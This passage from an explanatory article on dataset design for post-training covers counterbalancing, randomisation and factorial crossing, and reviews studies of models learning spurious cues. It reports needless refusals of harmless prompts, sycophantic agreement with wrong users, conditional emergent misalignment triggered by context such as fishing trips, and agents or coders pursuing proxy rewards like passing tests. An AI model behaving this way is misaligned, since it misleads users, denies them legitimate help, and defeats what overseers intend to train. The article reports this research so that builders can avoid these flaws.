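With 100 examples in each cell, the dataset has 1,600 examples. Each teacher writes 400 of them, 100 in each subject and 100 in each format. Knowing the teacher, subject or format alone therefore gives no clue to the other two. Including every combination of teacher, subject and format would take 64 cells instead of 16.

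The drawback of this saving is that subject and format together determine the teacher. Teacher B, for example, writes every mathematics list. If B tends to end with a summary, the model may learn to add summaries to mathematics lists, and nobody could tell from the data whether the summaries came from the teacher or from that combination of subject and format. The builder could fix this by making three more squares, each with the letters shifted one place further than in the last. Together, the four squares would cover all 64 combinations.

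The square also doesn't balance the behaviour being taught. If the dataset is meant to teach a model to accept true claims and correct false ones, the builder still has to put 50 examples of each in every cell. Otherwise one teacher might write most of the corrections, and its style would then predict whether a response is a correction.

Carry-over is a further problem when the rows of the table are used as task orders. The rows are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Task B comes directly after A in three of the four, so any carry-over from A falls mostly on B. In 1949 the statistician E. J. Williams published designs that avoid this. One such design for four tasks is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each task still occurs once in every position and comes directly after each other task once. With an odd number of tasks, the method needs two squares.

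Conversations with several turns are sequences in post-training data. Earlier exchanges can change a model's behaviour, as they did when Tülu 3 wrongly rejected fewer true inventions later in a conversation. A builder could let A to D stand for a request for an explanation, a request for code, a harmful request and a false claim, and write conversations in the four Williams orders. Refusals would then be no more common in the last turn than in the first, and no more common after code than after an explanation. This application is hypothetical, and of the earlier turns it balances only the one immediately before. A request for an explanation and then one for code would always be followed by a false claim, so a model could still learn that pattern.

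### Questions with both answers

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. If every item in a questionnaire on sociability resembles "I enjoy parties", this habit will look like sociability. Survey designers therefore include reverse-keyed items, such as "I prefer to spend my evenings alone", where agreement lowers the sociability score.

Suppose a person answers items on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. Their attitude moves each answer by t, and their habit of agreeing adds g. They answer 3 + t + g to an ordinary item and 3 − t + g to a reverse-keyed one. The designer scores the reverse-keyed answer by subtracting it from 6, which gives 3 + t − g. The two scores average 3 + t, so the habit of agreeing cancels out.

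A post-training set of yes/no questions is counterbalanced when half the correct answers are yes and half are no. For example, it could include both "Is 91 divisible by 7?" (yes) and "Is 91 a prime number?" (no). If most of the answers in an SFT dataset were yes, a model could do well by answering yes regardless of the question. Similarly, if every user objection in data meant to reduce sycophancy is wrong, the model can learn to reject all objections without checking them.

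The split has to hold within each kind of question as well as overall. In Tülu 3's data, for example, adding true-premise questions in another format would have balanced the totals, but "When did X invent Y?" would still have signalled that the user was wrong.

### Harmful and harmless prompts that look alike

Researchers have tested matched data most directly in refusal training. The nuisance variable there is the wording or topic that harmful requests share with harmless ones. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" contains an alarming word, but the model should answer it.

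*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows that models can learn to associate single words with refusal. The experiment used 256 harmful prompts whose responses gave a rationale but no explicit refusal. In each of five versions of the data, the researchers chose one word, such as "kill" or "drug", and added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 responses whose prompts contained that word. The trained model complied less often with harmless prompts containing the word, while its compliance with other harmless prompts stayed largely the same.

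The obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts that the model should answer, but which ones matters more than how many. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained models to refuse harmful prompts and compared two sets of harmless ones. One had about 22,000 prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The other had only 248, which GPT-4o had made by removing the harmful part of a harmful training prompt and keeping the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. These are results for a version of Llama 3 that seldom refused anything before training:

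| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general prompts | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Mathematics problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Alarming but harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts not refused (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched prompts prevented many needless refusals but made the model somewhat less safe, and it still refused far more harmless prompts than before training. The size of the gain may also be misleading, because the baseline is an unusually poor one: a model that refuses nearly every mathematics problem after training on 22,000 answered prompts.

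In a better test of matching, Xue and colleagues made the harmless prompts gradually less similar to the harmful ones. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% with the original matched prompts to 54.6% and then 60.3% with the less similar versions, while the failure rate on SorryBench fell from 8.0% to about 4%. All of these prompts came from the same harmful examples, so their similarity to those examples is the most likely reason for the difference.

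López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried matching within a single topic. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other political questions. Training on refusals alone can easily make the model refuse too much. One version of their refusal data raised needless refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, from 2% to 74%.

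A language model then wrote harmless counterparts of harmful training prompts, on the same subject but with a different intent. Adding 4,986 of these to data with 32,405 harmful prompts reduced refusals in 1,539 new pairs of harmless and harmful prompts. Refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, or about 443 fewer, and refusals of the harmful prompts fell from 91.88% to 87.72%, or about 64 fewer.

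There were 6.5 harmful prompts for each harmless counterpart. The two groups can still be counterbalanced at this ratio if topics and wording have similar shares in both, but López-Ávila and colleagues did not report those shares. Their result also doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because they compared results with and without the extra prompts. Training also treated the harmless examples differently, by keeping the model's output close to that of the original model.

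A builder could also use a ready-made collection such as *FalseReject* (2025), which has 16,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, in 44 categories, and about 15,000 training responses. Such a collection supplies only the harmless prompts, and their topics and wording still have to match those of the harmful prompts in the builder's own data.

### When the teacher is the quality label

Counterbalancing is harder when the nuisance variable is also the source of the labels. In OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs, every chosen response was chosen only because the larger teacher wrote it. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels in a random half of the pairs would stop the teacher from predicting the label, but it would also stop quality from predicting it. In any pair, the better response would be equally likely to be chosen or rejected, so the best-fitting DPO reward would score both responses the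 same and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran controls that show how strongly the direction of the preference labels affects what a model learns. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on pairs of responses and varied the number of sections with bold headings in each response. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 such sections on average. Training it to prefer three sections over two raised the average to 81.1, while training it to prefer two over three lowered it to 1.1. When both responses had three sections, the average was 6.1. They did not test an even mixture of the two directions, but it should also have little effect.

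Keeping the roles fixed preserves the lesson about quality but adds everything else that distinguishes the teachers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well a single feature predicts the label in this case. If the feature occurs in a share p_c of the chosen teacher's responses and p_r of the rejected teacher's, guessing from it alone is right with probability

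1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2.

A habit found in 90% of one teacher's responses and 30% of the other's would predict 80% of the labels. In one dataset, Gemma 2 27B wrote a longer response than Gemma 2 9B in 87% of pairs. In another, where a judge model had ranked responses from many models, the chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs.

The evidence on how much this harms a model is mixed. Curci and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model on datasets with the same prompts but different responses. The dataset ranked by a judge raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points, while those built from fixed pairs of teachers lowered it by 0.1 points on average. But Geng and colleagues matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks by always preferring a 3-billion-parameter model's responses over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The two studies used different trained models, teachers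 and prompts, so either result may depend on its setting. Benchmark averages can also miss side effects such as OLMo 3's increased sycophancy.

Curci and colleagues also tried nine teachers in three tiers of ability, always choosing the response from the higher tier. This improved the average score of three of the four models they trained compared with fixed pairs, but the results stayed well below those from judge-ranked data. One reason may be that the design was only partly counterbalanced. Middle-tier responses were chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, but top-tier responses were always chosen and bottom-tier responses always rejected.

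To have each teacher write both chosen and rejected responses, with the better response still chosen in every pair, a builder needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on who wrote the response. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, and a person or a judge model can compare other responses without seeing the teachers' names. Suppose the stronger teacher's response is better on 800 of 1,000 prompts and the weaker teacher's on 200. The builder can keep the 200 pairs in which the weaker teacher did better and a random 200 of the other 800, and discard the remaining 600. Each teacher then wrote half of the chosen responses, and the chosen response is always the better one.

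The builder should make this selection separately for each subject. If a teacher were always chosen in mathematics and always rejected in history, its roles would balance overall, but its style would still predict the label within each subject. Curci and colleagues make the same point about single features. A teacher might use headings more than its partner in mathematics and less in history, so the differences cancel overall, but a model can still exploit them within each subject.

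Another option is to take the chosen and rejected responses from the same model, so that the teacher gives no clue to which is which. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of building safety data from the same 10,000 prompts. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model in training wrote every rejected one, 56% of jailbreak attempts on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded. This fell to 30% when a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool of 11 models, and to 16% when it picked them from the trained model's own responses. The three methods ranked in the same order for all six models tested. A model's own responses are also more familiar to it than those of other models, which may explain part of the gain.

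Wang and colleagues also tried to correct individual differences between the two sources. They used data that paired an existing dataset's chosen responses with the trained model's own. The attack success rate was 51% before any correction, 49% with average length matched, 60% with stray formatting removed, and 53% with relevance matched. Balancing the teacher itself also covers differences that nobody has thought to measure.

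Even when the teachers' names are hidden, a quality judgement can depend partly on which teacher wrote the text. In Yang and colleagues' data, a simple classifier based on word frequencies could tell which of seven models had written a description 99.5% of the time. In 66% of pairs, people preferred the description from the model with the higher overall win rate. This may partly reflect real differences in quality, but a judge trained on such labels can learn to recognise the usual winner. Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the winners within each pairing of models, as in the selection of 400 pairs above, though they did not test this.

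Balancing the winners also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose the judge is wrong on 10% of the same 1,000 pairs, regardless of which teacher gave the better response. It will credit the weaker teacher with 260 wins, of which 180 are real and 80 belong to the stronger teacher. If the builder keeps all 260 and adds 260 of the stronger teacher's wins, about 17% of the labels in the balanced set will be wrong. The judge therefore has to be more accurate when the weaker teacher wins less often.

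## Randomising nuisance variables

Randomisation can deal even with nuisance variables that nobody has listed, whereas counterbalancing starts from a list. Suppose a builder has 1,000 system prompts (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) and shuffles them among 1,000 examples, 500 of which call for code and 500 for prose. A system prompt may be long or short, stern or friendly, carefully written or full of typos. Because all these features belong to the prompt, shuffling the prompts breaks the link between every feature and the behaviour at once, apart from chance variation.

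### Assignment, sampling and variety

Random assignment uses a random draw to set the level of the nuisance variable, regardless of the behaviour. Random sampling only determines which examples enter the dataset, so it tends to reproduce any confound in the source. For example, if 90% of the code prompts in a large pool are formal and only 10% of the other prompts are, a random sample of 1,000 will have nearly the same proportions and therefore the same confound.

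Variety alone gives even less assurance that a nuisance variable is unrelated to the behaviour. If a builder wrote 500 different formal openings for the code prompts and 500 different plain ones for the rest, formality would still predict the behaviour every time.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested varied training data with a link of this kind. The researchers generated poisonous recipes for 3,000 different fish dishes and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes, then trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous. On general questions, the model showed no sign of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harm can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Asking how to make a quick buck "in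 the maritime industry" gave 4.3%, compared with none when those words were left out. The rates are low, but they show that using hundreds of different fish dishes did not stop the model from learning what the harmful recipes had in common.

### How uneven chance can be

Random assignment still leaves small imbalances. Suppose half of the 1,000 system prompts mention a company. After the shuffle, the share that do so will differ slightly between the 500 examples with code and the 500 with prose. The standard deviation of this difference is

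√(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. About two-thirds of shuffles give a smaller gap than that, and about 95% give one below 6.2 points.

But mentioning a company is only one feature. If the system prompts have 1,000 independent features, each present in half of them, the largest gap will typically be about 3.4 standard deviations, or 11 percentage points. A rule that guessed the behaviour from that one feature would be right on about 55% of the examples. With 100,000 examples, each with its own system prompt, the standard deviation is ten times smaller. The largest of the 1,000 gaps is then about 1.1 points, and the rule is right about 50.5% of the time. More data therefore shrinks these chance gaps, but it doesn't reduce a confound built into the source.

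A model can also combine features, which makes small datasets riskier than the gaps in single features suggest. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features unrelated to the behaviour, some weighted sum of the features will almost always fit every label. With 100,000 examples, the best weighted sum of the same features would fit only about 54% of the training labels.

Random assignment is less likely to balance rare features. A word that appears in just 10 of the system prompts has an 11% probability of splitting 8 to 2 or worse between the behaviours. Among 1,000 such words, about 110 would be that uneven, and about two would occur with one behaviour only. In a larger dataset, each of these words would appear more often, but new rare words would appear too. Each rare word affects few examples, but a model can learn from a few, as Tülu 3 did from the prompts that taught it who had made it.

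If the builder knows in advance that a feature matters, blocking removes the imbalance. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 system prompts are in French. The builder shuffles those separately and assigns exactly 200 to each behaviour, then does the same with the other 600, assigning 300 to each. This balances language perfectly, and the shuffle within each block still balances the other features on average. But each additional two-level feature doubles the number of blocks, so ten such features make 1,024 blocks, more than the number of system prompts.

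Re-randomisation can balance a somewhat longer list of features. The builder chooses the features to check and the largest gap to accept, then reshuffles until every gap is within that limit. With 20 independent features and a limit of 3.2 points, about one shuffle in 2,000 passes, and a computer can find one quickly. With 1,000 features, practically none would pass at that limit. Raising it to 9.5 points lets through about one in 15, but this hardly improves on the largest gap of 11 points that a single shuffle would give. Someone analysing an experiment has to allow for the rejected shuffles when calculating statistical significance, but the builder of a training set has no such calculation to make.

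### Many examples from one template

All of this arithmetic assumes a separate draw for each example. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described what goes wrong without one, calling the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose an experimenter finds that people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, and concludes that nouns in general are easier to recognise. The usual analysis checked whether the result would hold for new participants, but not for new words. Those particular nouns might be short or familiar. Testing a thousand more people on the same 40 words would not rule this out, because the sample of words would still be small. Choosing enough materials to represent the kind of thing under study is called stimulus sampling.

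Prompt templates raise the same problem. Suppose a builder writes five templates for code prompts and five others for prose, and fills each with 100 topics. This produces 1,000 prompts, but a feature such as an opening greeting varies across only ten templates. If half of all possible templates have the feature, the difference in how often it appears for the two behaviours has a standard deviation of 32 percentage points by chance, ten times the earlier figure. Of 1,000 independent features like this, about two would appear in all five templates for one behaviour and in none for the other.

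Survey statisticians have a formula for how much such clustered data is worth. With n examples in groups of m, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. If ρ is 0.5, then 500 prompts from five templates are worth about 10 independent ones, while 500 prompts from 50 templates are worth about 91. A builder with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on new templates before adding topics to the old ones. The formula concerns the precision of an average, so it offers only a rough guide to what a model will learn.

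Using every template with both behaviours removes the confound but does not add templates. The data would still not show that the behaviour should extend to prompts with an unfamiliar form. Tülu 3's questions about false inventions, for example, varied in content but shared one form.

A name can suggest a user's sex, age or country, so a thousand conversations that share eight names sample those associations only eight times. Personas bring more associations than names do, including vocabulary, manners and interests. If one language model invents all the personas, they may also resemble one another, and hundreds could provide only as much variety as a much smaller set. The builder should count the distinct names, personas or system prompts that occur with each behaviour, as well as the examples.

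### Training prompts that become conditions

At the extreme, every training example has the same system prompt, so the prompt cannot predict which behaviour comes next and is not a confound among the examples. But the data also doesn't show that the new behaviour should continue when the prompt is absent.

The best evidence on this comes from inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer adds a request for an unwanted trait to the training prompts and leaves the request out when people use the model. Ideally, only the unwanted trait then depends on the request, out of everything the model learned. In another paper with the same main title, Wichers and colleagues (2025) use a number k to describe how much of a trait's change carries over to prompts without the request. It equals 1 if training changes the trait as much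 without the request as with it.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a fixed prompt can reduce the carry-over of wanted traits too. They trained models on pairs of traits, one to keep and one to suppress, and compared a single wording of the request with many rephrasings, usually thousands. These are the main results:

| Trait to keep / trait to suppress | One fixed request | Many rephrasings |
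|---|---|---|
| French / capital letters | Wanted trait almost lost | Wanted trait returns, unwanted stays low |
| French / playfulness | Both suppressed | Wanted trait mostly returns, unwanted rises slightly |
| Spanish / capital letters, each suppressed in turn | Both suppressed | Both return |
| Bad medical advice / emergent misalignment | Both suppressed | Bad advice mostly returns, misalignment only slightly suppressed |
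| Insecure code / emergent misalignment | One of two requests reduces misalignment | Reduction disappears |

In the last two rows, the trait to keep is harmful and stands in for whatever narrow skill a dataset is meant to teach. That trait causes the misalignment, so keeping it without the misalignment is harder than separating French from capital letters.

Prompts with no bearing on either trait had similar effects in several experiments. Some traits trained with an irrelevant fact in the prompt, such as one about the metal bismuth, were weaker when the fact was left out. Riché and Warncke also measured less misalignment when they trained on insecure code with one neutral, standard system prompt and tested with another than when they used the same prompt for both. In the Spanish experiment, however, irrelevant prompts made the traits carry over better. Each result comes from a single training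 run, mostly on small models, so the size of any one effect is uncertain. The return of suppressed traits after rephrasing is better supported. It was strong in five of the nine comparisons, but in two others only the unwanted trait returned, and two were inconclusive.

The return of the unwanted trait is a drawback of inoculation prompting, but in ordinary data, where every trait is wanted, the same result is a reason to vary the system prompt. The builder should choose the system prompt at random, independently of the behaviour, and leave it out of some examples if the model will also have to work without one.

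A builder can also make one trait appear only with a certain kind of prompt, while another appears with or without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, used data in which 95% of the examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5% showed only the wanted one. The examples with both traits always had a prompt requesting the unwanted trait. Depending on the condition, the other examples had the same request, one ordinary prompt, or a variety of prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. Apart from the prompts, the examples were identical in all three conditions.

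Averaged over six pairs of traits, the ordinary prompt preserved more of the wanted trait than the request did, and also led to less of the unwanted trait when nobody had asked for it. Varied prompts reduced the unwanted trait further, with no clear change in the wanted one. In the training data, the prompt is deliberately confounded with the unwanted trait, which occurs only with the request, while the wanted trait occurs with every prompt. The method depends on sorting the examples correctly. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately put mixed examples under the varied prompts, the unwanted trait appeared much more often, but putting clean examples under the request did little harm.

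Many rephrasings that all mean the same thing may also amount to only a few distinct variants. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a model with several wordings of a system prompt, each containing an invented word for a quarantined setting. The model's behaviour was still sensitive to prompts such as "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode", which did not contain the invented word. Dubiński and colleagues tested a dataset in which users explained, in many different ways, that they wanted insecure code for teaching. Models trained on this dataset had seemed well behaved in earlier tests, but GPT-4.1 trained on it showed significant misalignment when the test prompts also mentioned education.

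Whether two prompts count as different may depend on how the model represents them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the activations they produced in two Qwen2.5 models. Prompts whose activations resembled those from training were more likely to bring back a suppressed trait, and similarity of activations predicted this better than similarity of wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours. If the finding holds more widely, a builder who counts distinct wordings will overestimate how varied the prompts are.

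### Randomised environments in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the builder can randomise the task itself. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this with the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 generated levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. Varying the layouts had not broken the link between the coin and the end of the level.

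Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 0 to 20% of the levels. Randomising 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and went to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. The text gives no exact rates, but in the comments on jbkjr and Langosco's 2021 post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the reader Adam Shimi took the plot to show a fall to about a third at 2%. Shimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose.

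The number of coins collected is a poor measure of what an agent has learned, because an agent that runs to the right collects many of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent reached a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that chose at random between three rightward moves did only 3.63 percentage points worse. Langosco and colleagues accounted for this by calculating how often an agent would run into an invisible coin.

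Complete randomisation was not necessary in CoinRun. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over only the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to collect them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. One possible reason is that an agent heading for the corner still finds cheese near it, so it loses little reward by ignoring where the cheese is.

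Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this reasoning exact. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute goal call for different actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most α in average reward. If training stops once an agent is within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with such an agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so they also trained agents in three maze games, with α between 0.001% and 10%. Agents pursued the wrong goal until α reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third.

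CoinRun's 2% is therefore not a safe share in general. Choosing levels by how badly the agent does on them also helps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that select levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best available reward. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels come up more often. Agents trained with the most advanced version pursued the intended goal at every share above zero, but that version needed the exact best reward for each level. With estimated rewards, it did worse than plain randomisation in one game.

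For language models, a comparable case would be a set of programming tasks where passing the supplied tests always means that the bug is gone. Random file names, tool names and programming languages would make these tasks look different, but passing the tests and fixing the bug would still earn the same reward. To separate the two, the builder needs some tasks where the tests miss the bug, and a scorer that can detect this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise assume a reliable reward in the unusual levels. Their thresholds come from small agents trained from scratch, whereas a language model has already learned what a bug is, so it may need a quite different share of such tasks. The prompt experiments above varied the context in SFT and do not settle this either. Wider variation might even have a drawback if it favours a general tendency to seek reward.

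### Features outside the draw

Randomisation protects against the features that a builder assigns and those that change along with them. If a language model rewrites a random half of the prompts in formal style, it may also lengthen the sentences and correct the spelling. Those changes don't predict the behaviour, because they occur equally often with each one. But if the code prompts came from a programmers' forum and the others from a cookery site, any differences in subject, length and layout that survive the rewriting would still predict the behaviour, however carefully the builder randomised the style.

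Some features are overlooked because they never vary. Riché and Warncke note that the special markers around a system prompt can act as a condition even when the prompt's content varies between examples. A model trained this way may behave differently when there is no system prompt. Another such feature is the absence of earlier conversation, which was part of the trigger for Tülu 3's false rejections.

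Later processing can also undo a good assignment. Suppose a quality filter is applied to the balanced thousand prompts, with 250 in each cell, and discards 20% of the formal prompts for code, 5% of the formal prompts for prose, and none of the plain ones. Formal wording now makes up 44% of the prompts for code and 49% of those for prose. This gap of just over 4 percentage points is larger than the typical chance imbalance. Clinical trials have the same problem when more patients drop out of one group than the other. A dataset builder can fix it more easily than a doctor can, by writing replacements for the discarded prompts in the same cell and running them through the filter until every cell is full.

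## Factorial crossing and reduced designs

A full factorial design includes every combination of the factors' levels. Suppose a dataset teaches a model to accept true claims and reject false ones, and its prompts vary in tone (polite or blunt) and format (a list or prose). Two tones, two formats and two behaviours make eight cells, so 1,000 examples divided equally put 125 in each. Within each combination of tone and format, half of the claims are then true, so tone and format do not help to predict the behaviour, even together.

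Balancing tone and format separately guarantees less than crossing them. Half of the polite prompts and half of the lists would call for acceptance, but the polite lists could all call for the same decision. The Latin square of teachers had the same weakness.

Crossing also provides coverage, because the model is trained on the behaviour in every setting the design includes. Fisher valued this because the effect of one factor can depend on the level of another (an interaction). For example, a fertiliser might help only on wet soil. Tülu 3's false rejections similarly depended on both the form of the question and the absence of earlier conversation.

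### Crossing a user's opinion with the truth

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, built a crossed dataset to stop models from agreeing with users who are wrong. Each example starts with a labelled text from one of 17 public datasets. For "this movie is great", labelled "positive sentiment", the true claim is that the text "is positive sentiment" and the false one is that it "is not positive sentiment". Separate random draws decide whether the example uses the true or the false claim, whether the user agrees with it, and whether "Agree" is option A or B. The right answer depends only on whether the claim is true, so a model that copies the user or always chooses A is right on about half of the examples.

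The template also draws the user's name from a list of 10,000 and varies the age and university. But every user is a professor with a PhD in linguistics, so the data do not show that the lesson applies to anyone else. This gap may matter little. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's stated wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, and the user's claimed level of expertise changed any one model's rate by no more than 4.4%.

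A claim that the model cannot judge would undermine the lesson, because the correct answer would look random to the model whatever the user said. Wei and colleagues therefore took 100,000 examples, removed the opinions and asked each model to judge the claims. They deleted the examples that the model got wrong, which left each model with its own training set. Because the models did not see the opinions, the filter could not create a link between opinion and truth. The filter does keep lucky guesses. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, half of the guesses will be correct and will make up a quarter of the remaining data.

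The researchers trained four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM, with 8 to 540 billion parameters, on a mix of five parts this data to one part ordinary instruction data. On questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, the models then repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10 percentage points less often. Another test used 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before this training, the three larger models rejected nearly all of the sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user did. Afterwards they rejected almost all of them in both cases. The smallest model got worse and accepted every sum. Without the filter, one of the 62-billion-parameter models behaved erratically.

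Crossing opinion with truth left another confound in the wording of the claims. As Wei and colleagues describe the template, true claims use "is" and false ones use "is not", so a model could answer every training example correctly by checking for the template's "not". The absurd sums contain no "not", so a model following this rule would accept them all, as the smallest model did. Wei and colleagues suggest that this model was too small to tell true claims from false ones. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that could not judge the claims would have had little else to learn from. The larger models cannot have relied on this rule alone, or they would have accepted the sums too.

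Crossing negation with truth would remove this confound. The builder would add the false claim that the text "is negative sentiment" and the true claim that it "is not negative sentiment". Crossing both factors with the user's opinion would give eight cells.

The test with absurd sums also covered only one of the four combinations of truth and opinion, because every sum was wrong and the user agreed with all of them. A model that contradicted every user would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues left out correct sums because the models could not reliably recognise them as correct, even when the user gave no opinion.

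### Later tests of the sycophancy data

Two later studies tried this remedy on small models, with different results. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) adapted it to 800 true/false questions and trained SmolLM3-3B on each question with and without a user's view. The share of test questions on which the user's view changed the answer fell from 24% to 1%, and was 2% with a prompt format absent from training. This was a single training run, and the test questions were the same synthetic kind as the training questions.

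In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used Wei and colleagues' code to train two Gemma 2 models. The 2-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic answers fell from 91% to 49% on survey questions about language-processing research, whose format resembles the training template. The rate fell only from 90% to 80% on philosophy questions, and it rose from 37% to 48% on 53 open-ended questions. The 9-billion-parameter model stayed at about 99% on both the research and the philosophy questions. The benefit does not carry over to every model and question format, and neither study explains why.

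Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. Their training sets differed in how closely a nuisance variable matched the label. In one task, a model judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the nuisance variable was whether the user had called it correct, called it incorrect or expressed uncertainty. In the other, the model judged from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, and the nuisance variable was gender. In the confounded training sets, the nuisance variable had a 95% association with the label, and the test set reversed that association. The table gives the average score for six models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The score is the probability that a model ranks two examples from different classes in the right order, so chance is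 0.5.

| Training | Mathematics (user's opinion) | Occupation (gender) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Confounded data | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

The models were already very sycophantic about mathematics before this training, so the balanced data corrected existing sycophancy as well as avoiding teaching more. The fine-tuning here trained the models to predict only the label. When it also trained them to predict the prompt, balanced data raised the mathematics score from 0.062 to 0.688.

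Matton and colleagues also derive how far a confound should shift a well-fitted model. Let Y be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and let s be the user's opinion. If opinion and content are independent once Y is fixed, the model's log-odds for Y = 1 are the log-odds from the content alone plus

λ(s) = ln[P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)].

In the confounded data, one opinion occurs in 95% of one class and 5% of the other, so λ is ±ln 19 and the opinion multiplies or divides the odds by 19. In balanced data, the opinion is equally common in both classes and λ is zero.

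With two nuisance variables, s in the formula can also stand for a pair of levels, such as polite and list. Balancing each variable separately makes λ zero for "polite" and for "list", but λ for the pair can still be nonzero. A full factorial crosses the variables, which makes λ zero for the pair too.

### Surveys that vary many attributes at once

Social scientists often study more attributes than they can fully cross. In a factorial survey, which the sociologist Peter Rossi developed, people judge short descriptions called vignettes. They might say what salary would be fair for a worker whose sex, age, education and job the researcher has drawn at random. In a conjoint experiment, respondents usually see two such descriptions, called profiles, side by side and choose the one they prefer. In 2014 Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto illustrated the method with an experiment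 in which Americans chose between immigrants described by nine attributes. Together, the respondents saw about 14,000 profiles, a small fraction of the possible combinations.

The researchers can need so few profiles because they want averages. For each attribute, they estimate how much changing it alters the chance that people choose the profile, averaged over the random values of all the other attributes. Every profile helps estimate every attribute's effect, and few combinations need to occur twice. But a language model in training can respond to particular combinations as well as to averages, so the same random draws give a dataset builder less assurance.

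Some combinations of attributes make no sense, such as a doctor with no formal education. Hainmueller and colleagues excluded them and randomised among the rest. Education then partly predicts occupation, so a fair comparison between doctors and cleaners has to use only the levels of education that the design allows for both.

This problem is easier to handle in training data. Suppose one factor is whether a message comes first or later in a conversation, and another is whether it asks a question or objects to an earlier answer. A first message cannot object to an earlier answer, so only three combinations are possible. The two factors are now correlated, but this does no harm if half of the claims in each remaining combination are true, because the behaviour only has to be independent of the nuisance variables taken together.

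### Half-fractions and aliasing

Six factors with four levels each make 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. If these factors describe the prompt and every combination needs both behaviours, there are 8,192 cells. At 100 examples per cell, the dataset would need 819,200, nearly as many as all of Tülu 3's SFT prompts. Complete crossings are more practical in tests whose factors have few levels. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) crosses six two-level factors, giving 64 conditions, to study how language models connect facts in a sentence.

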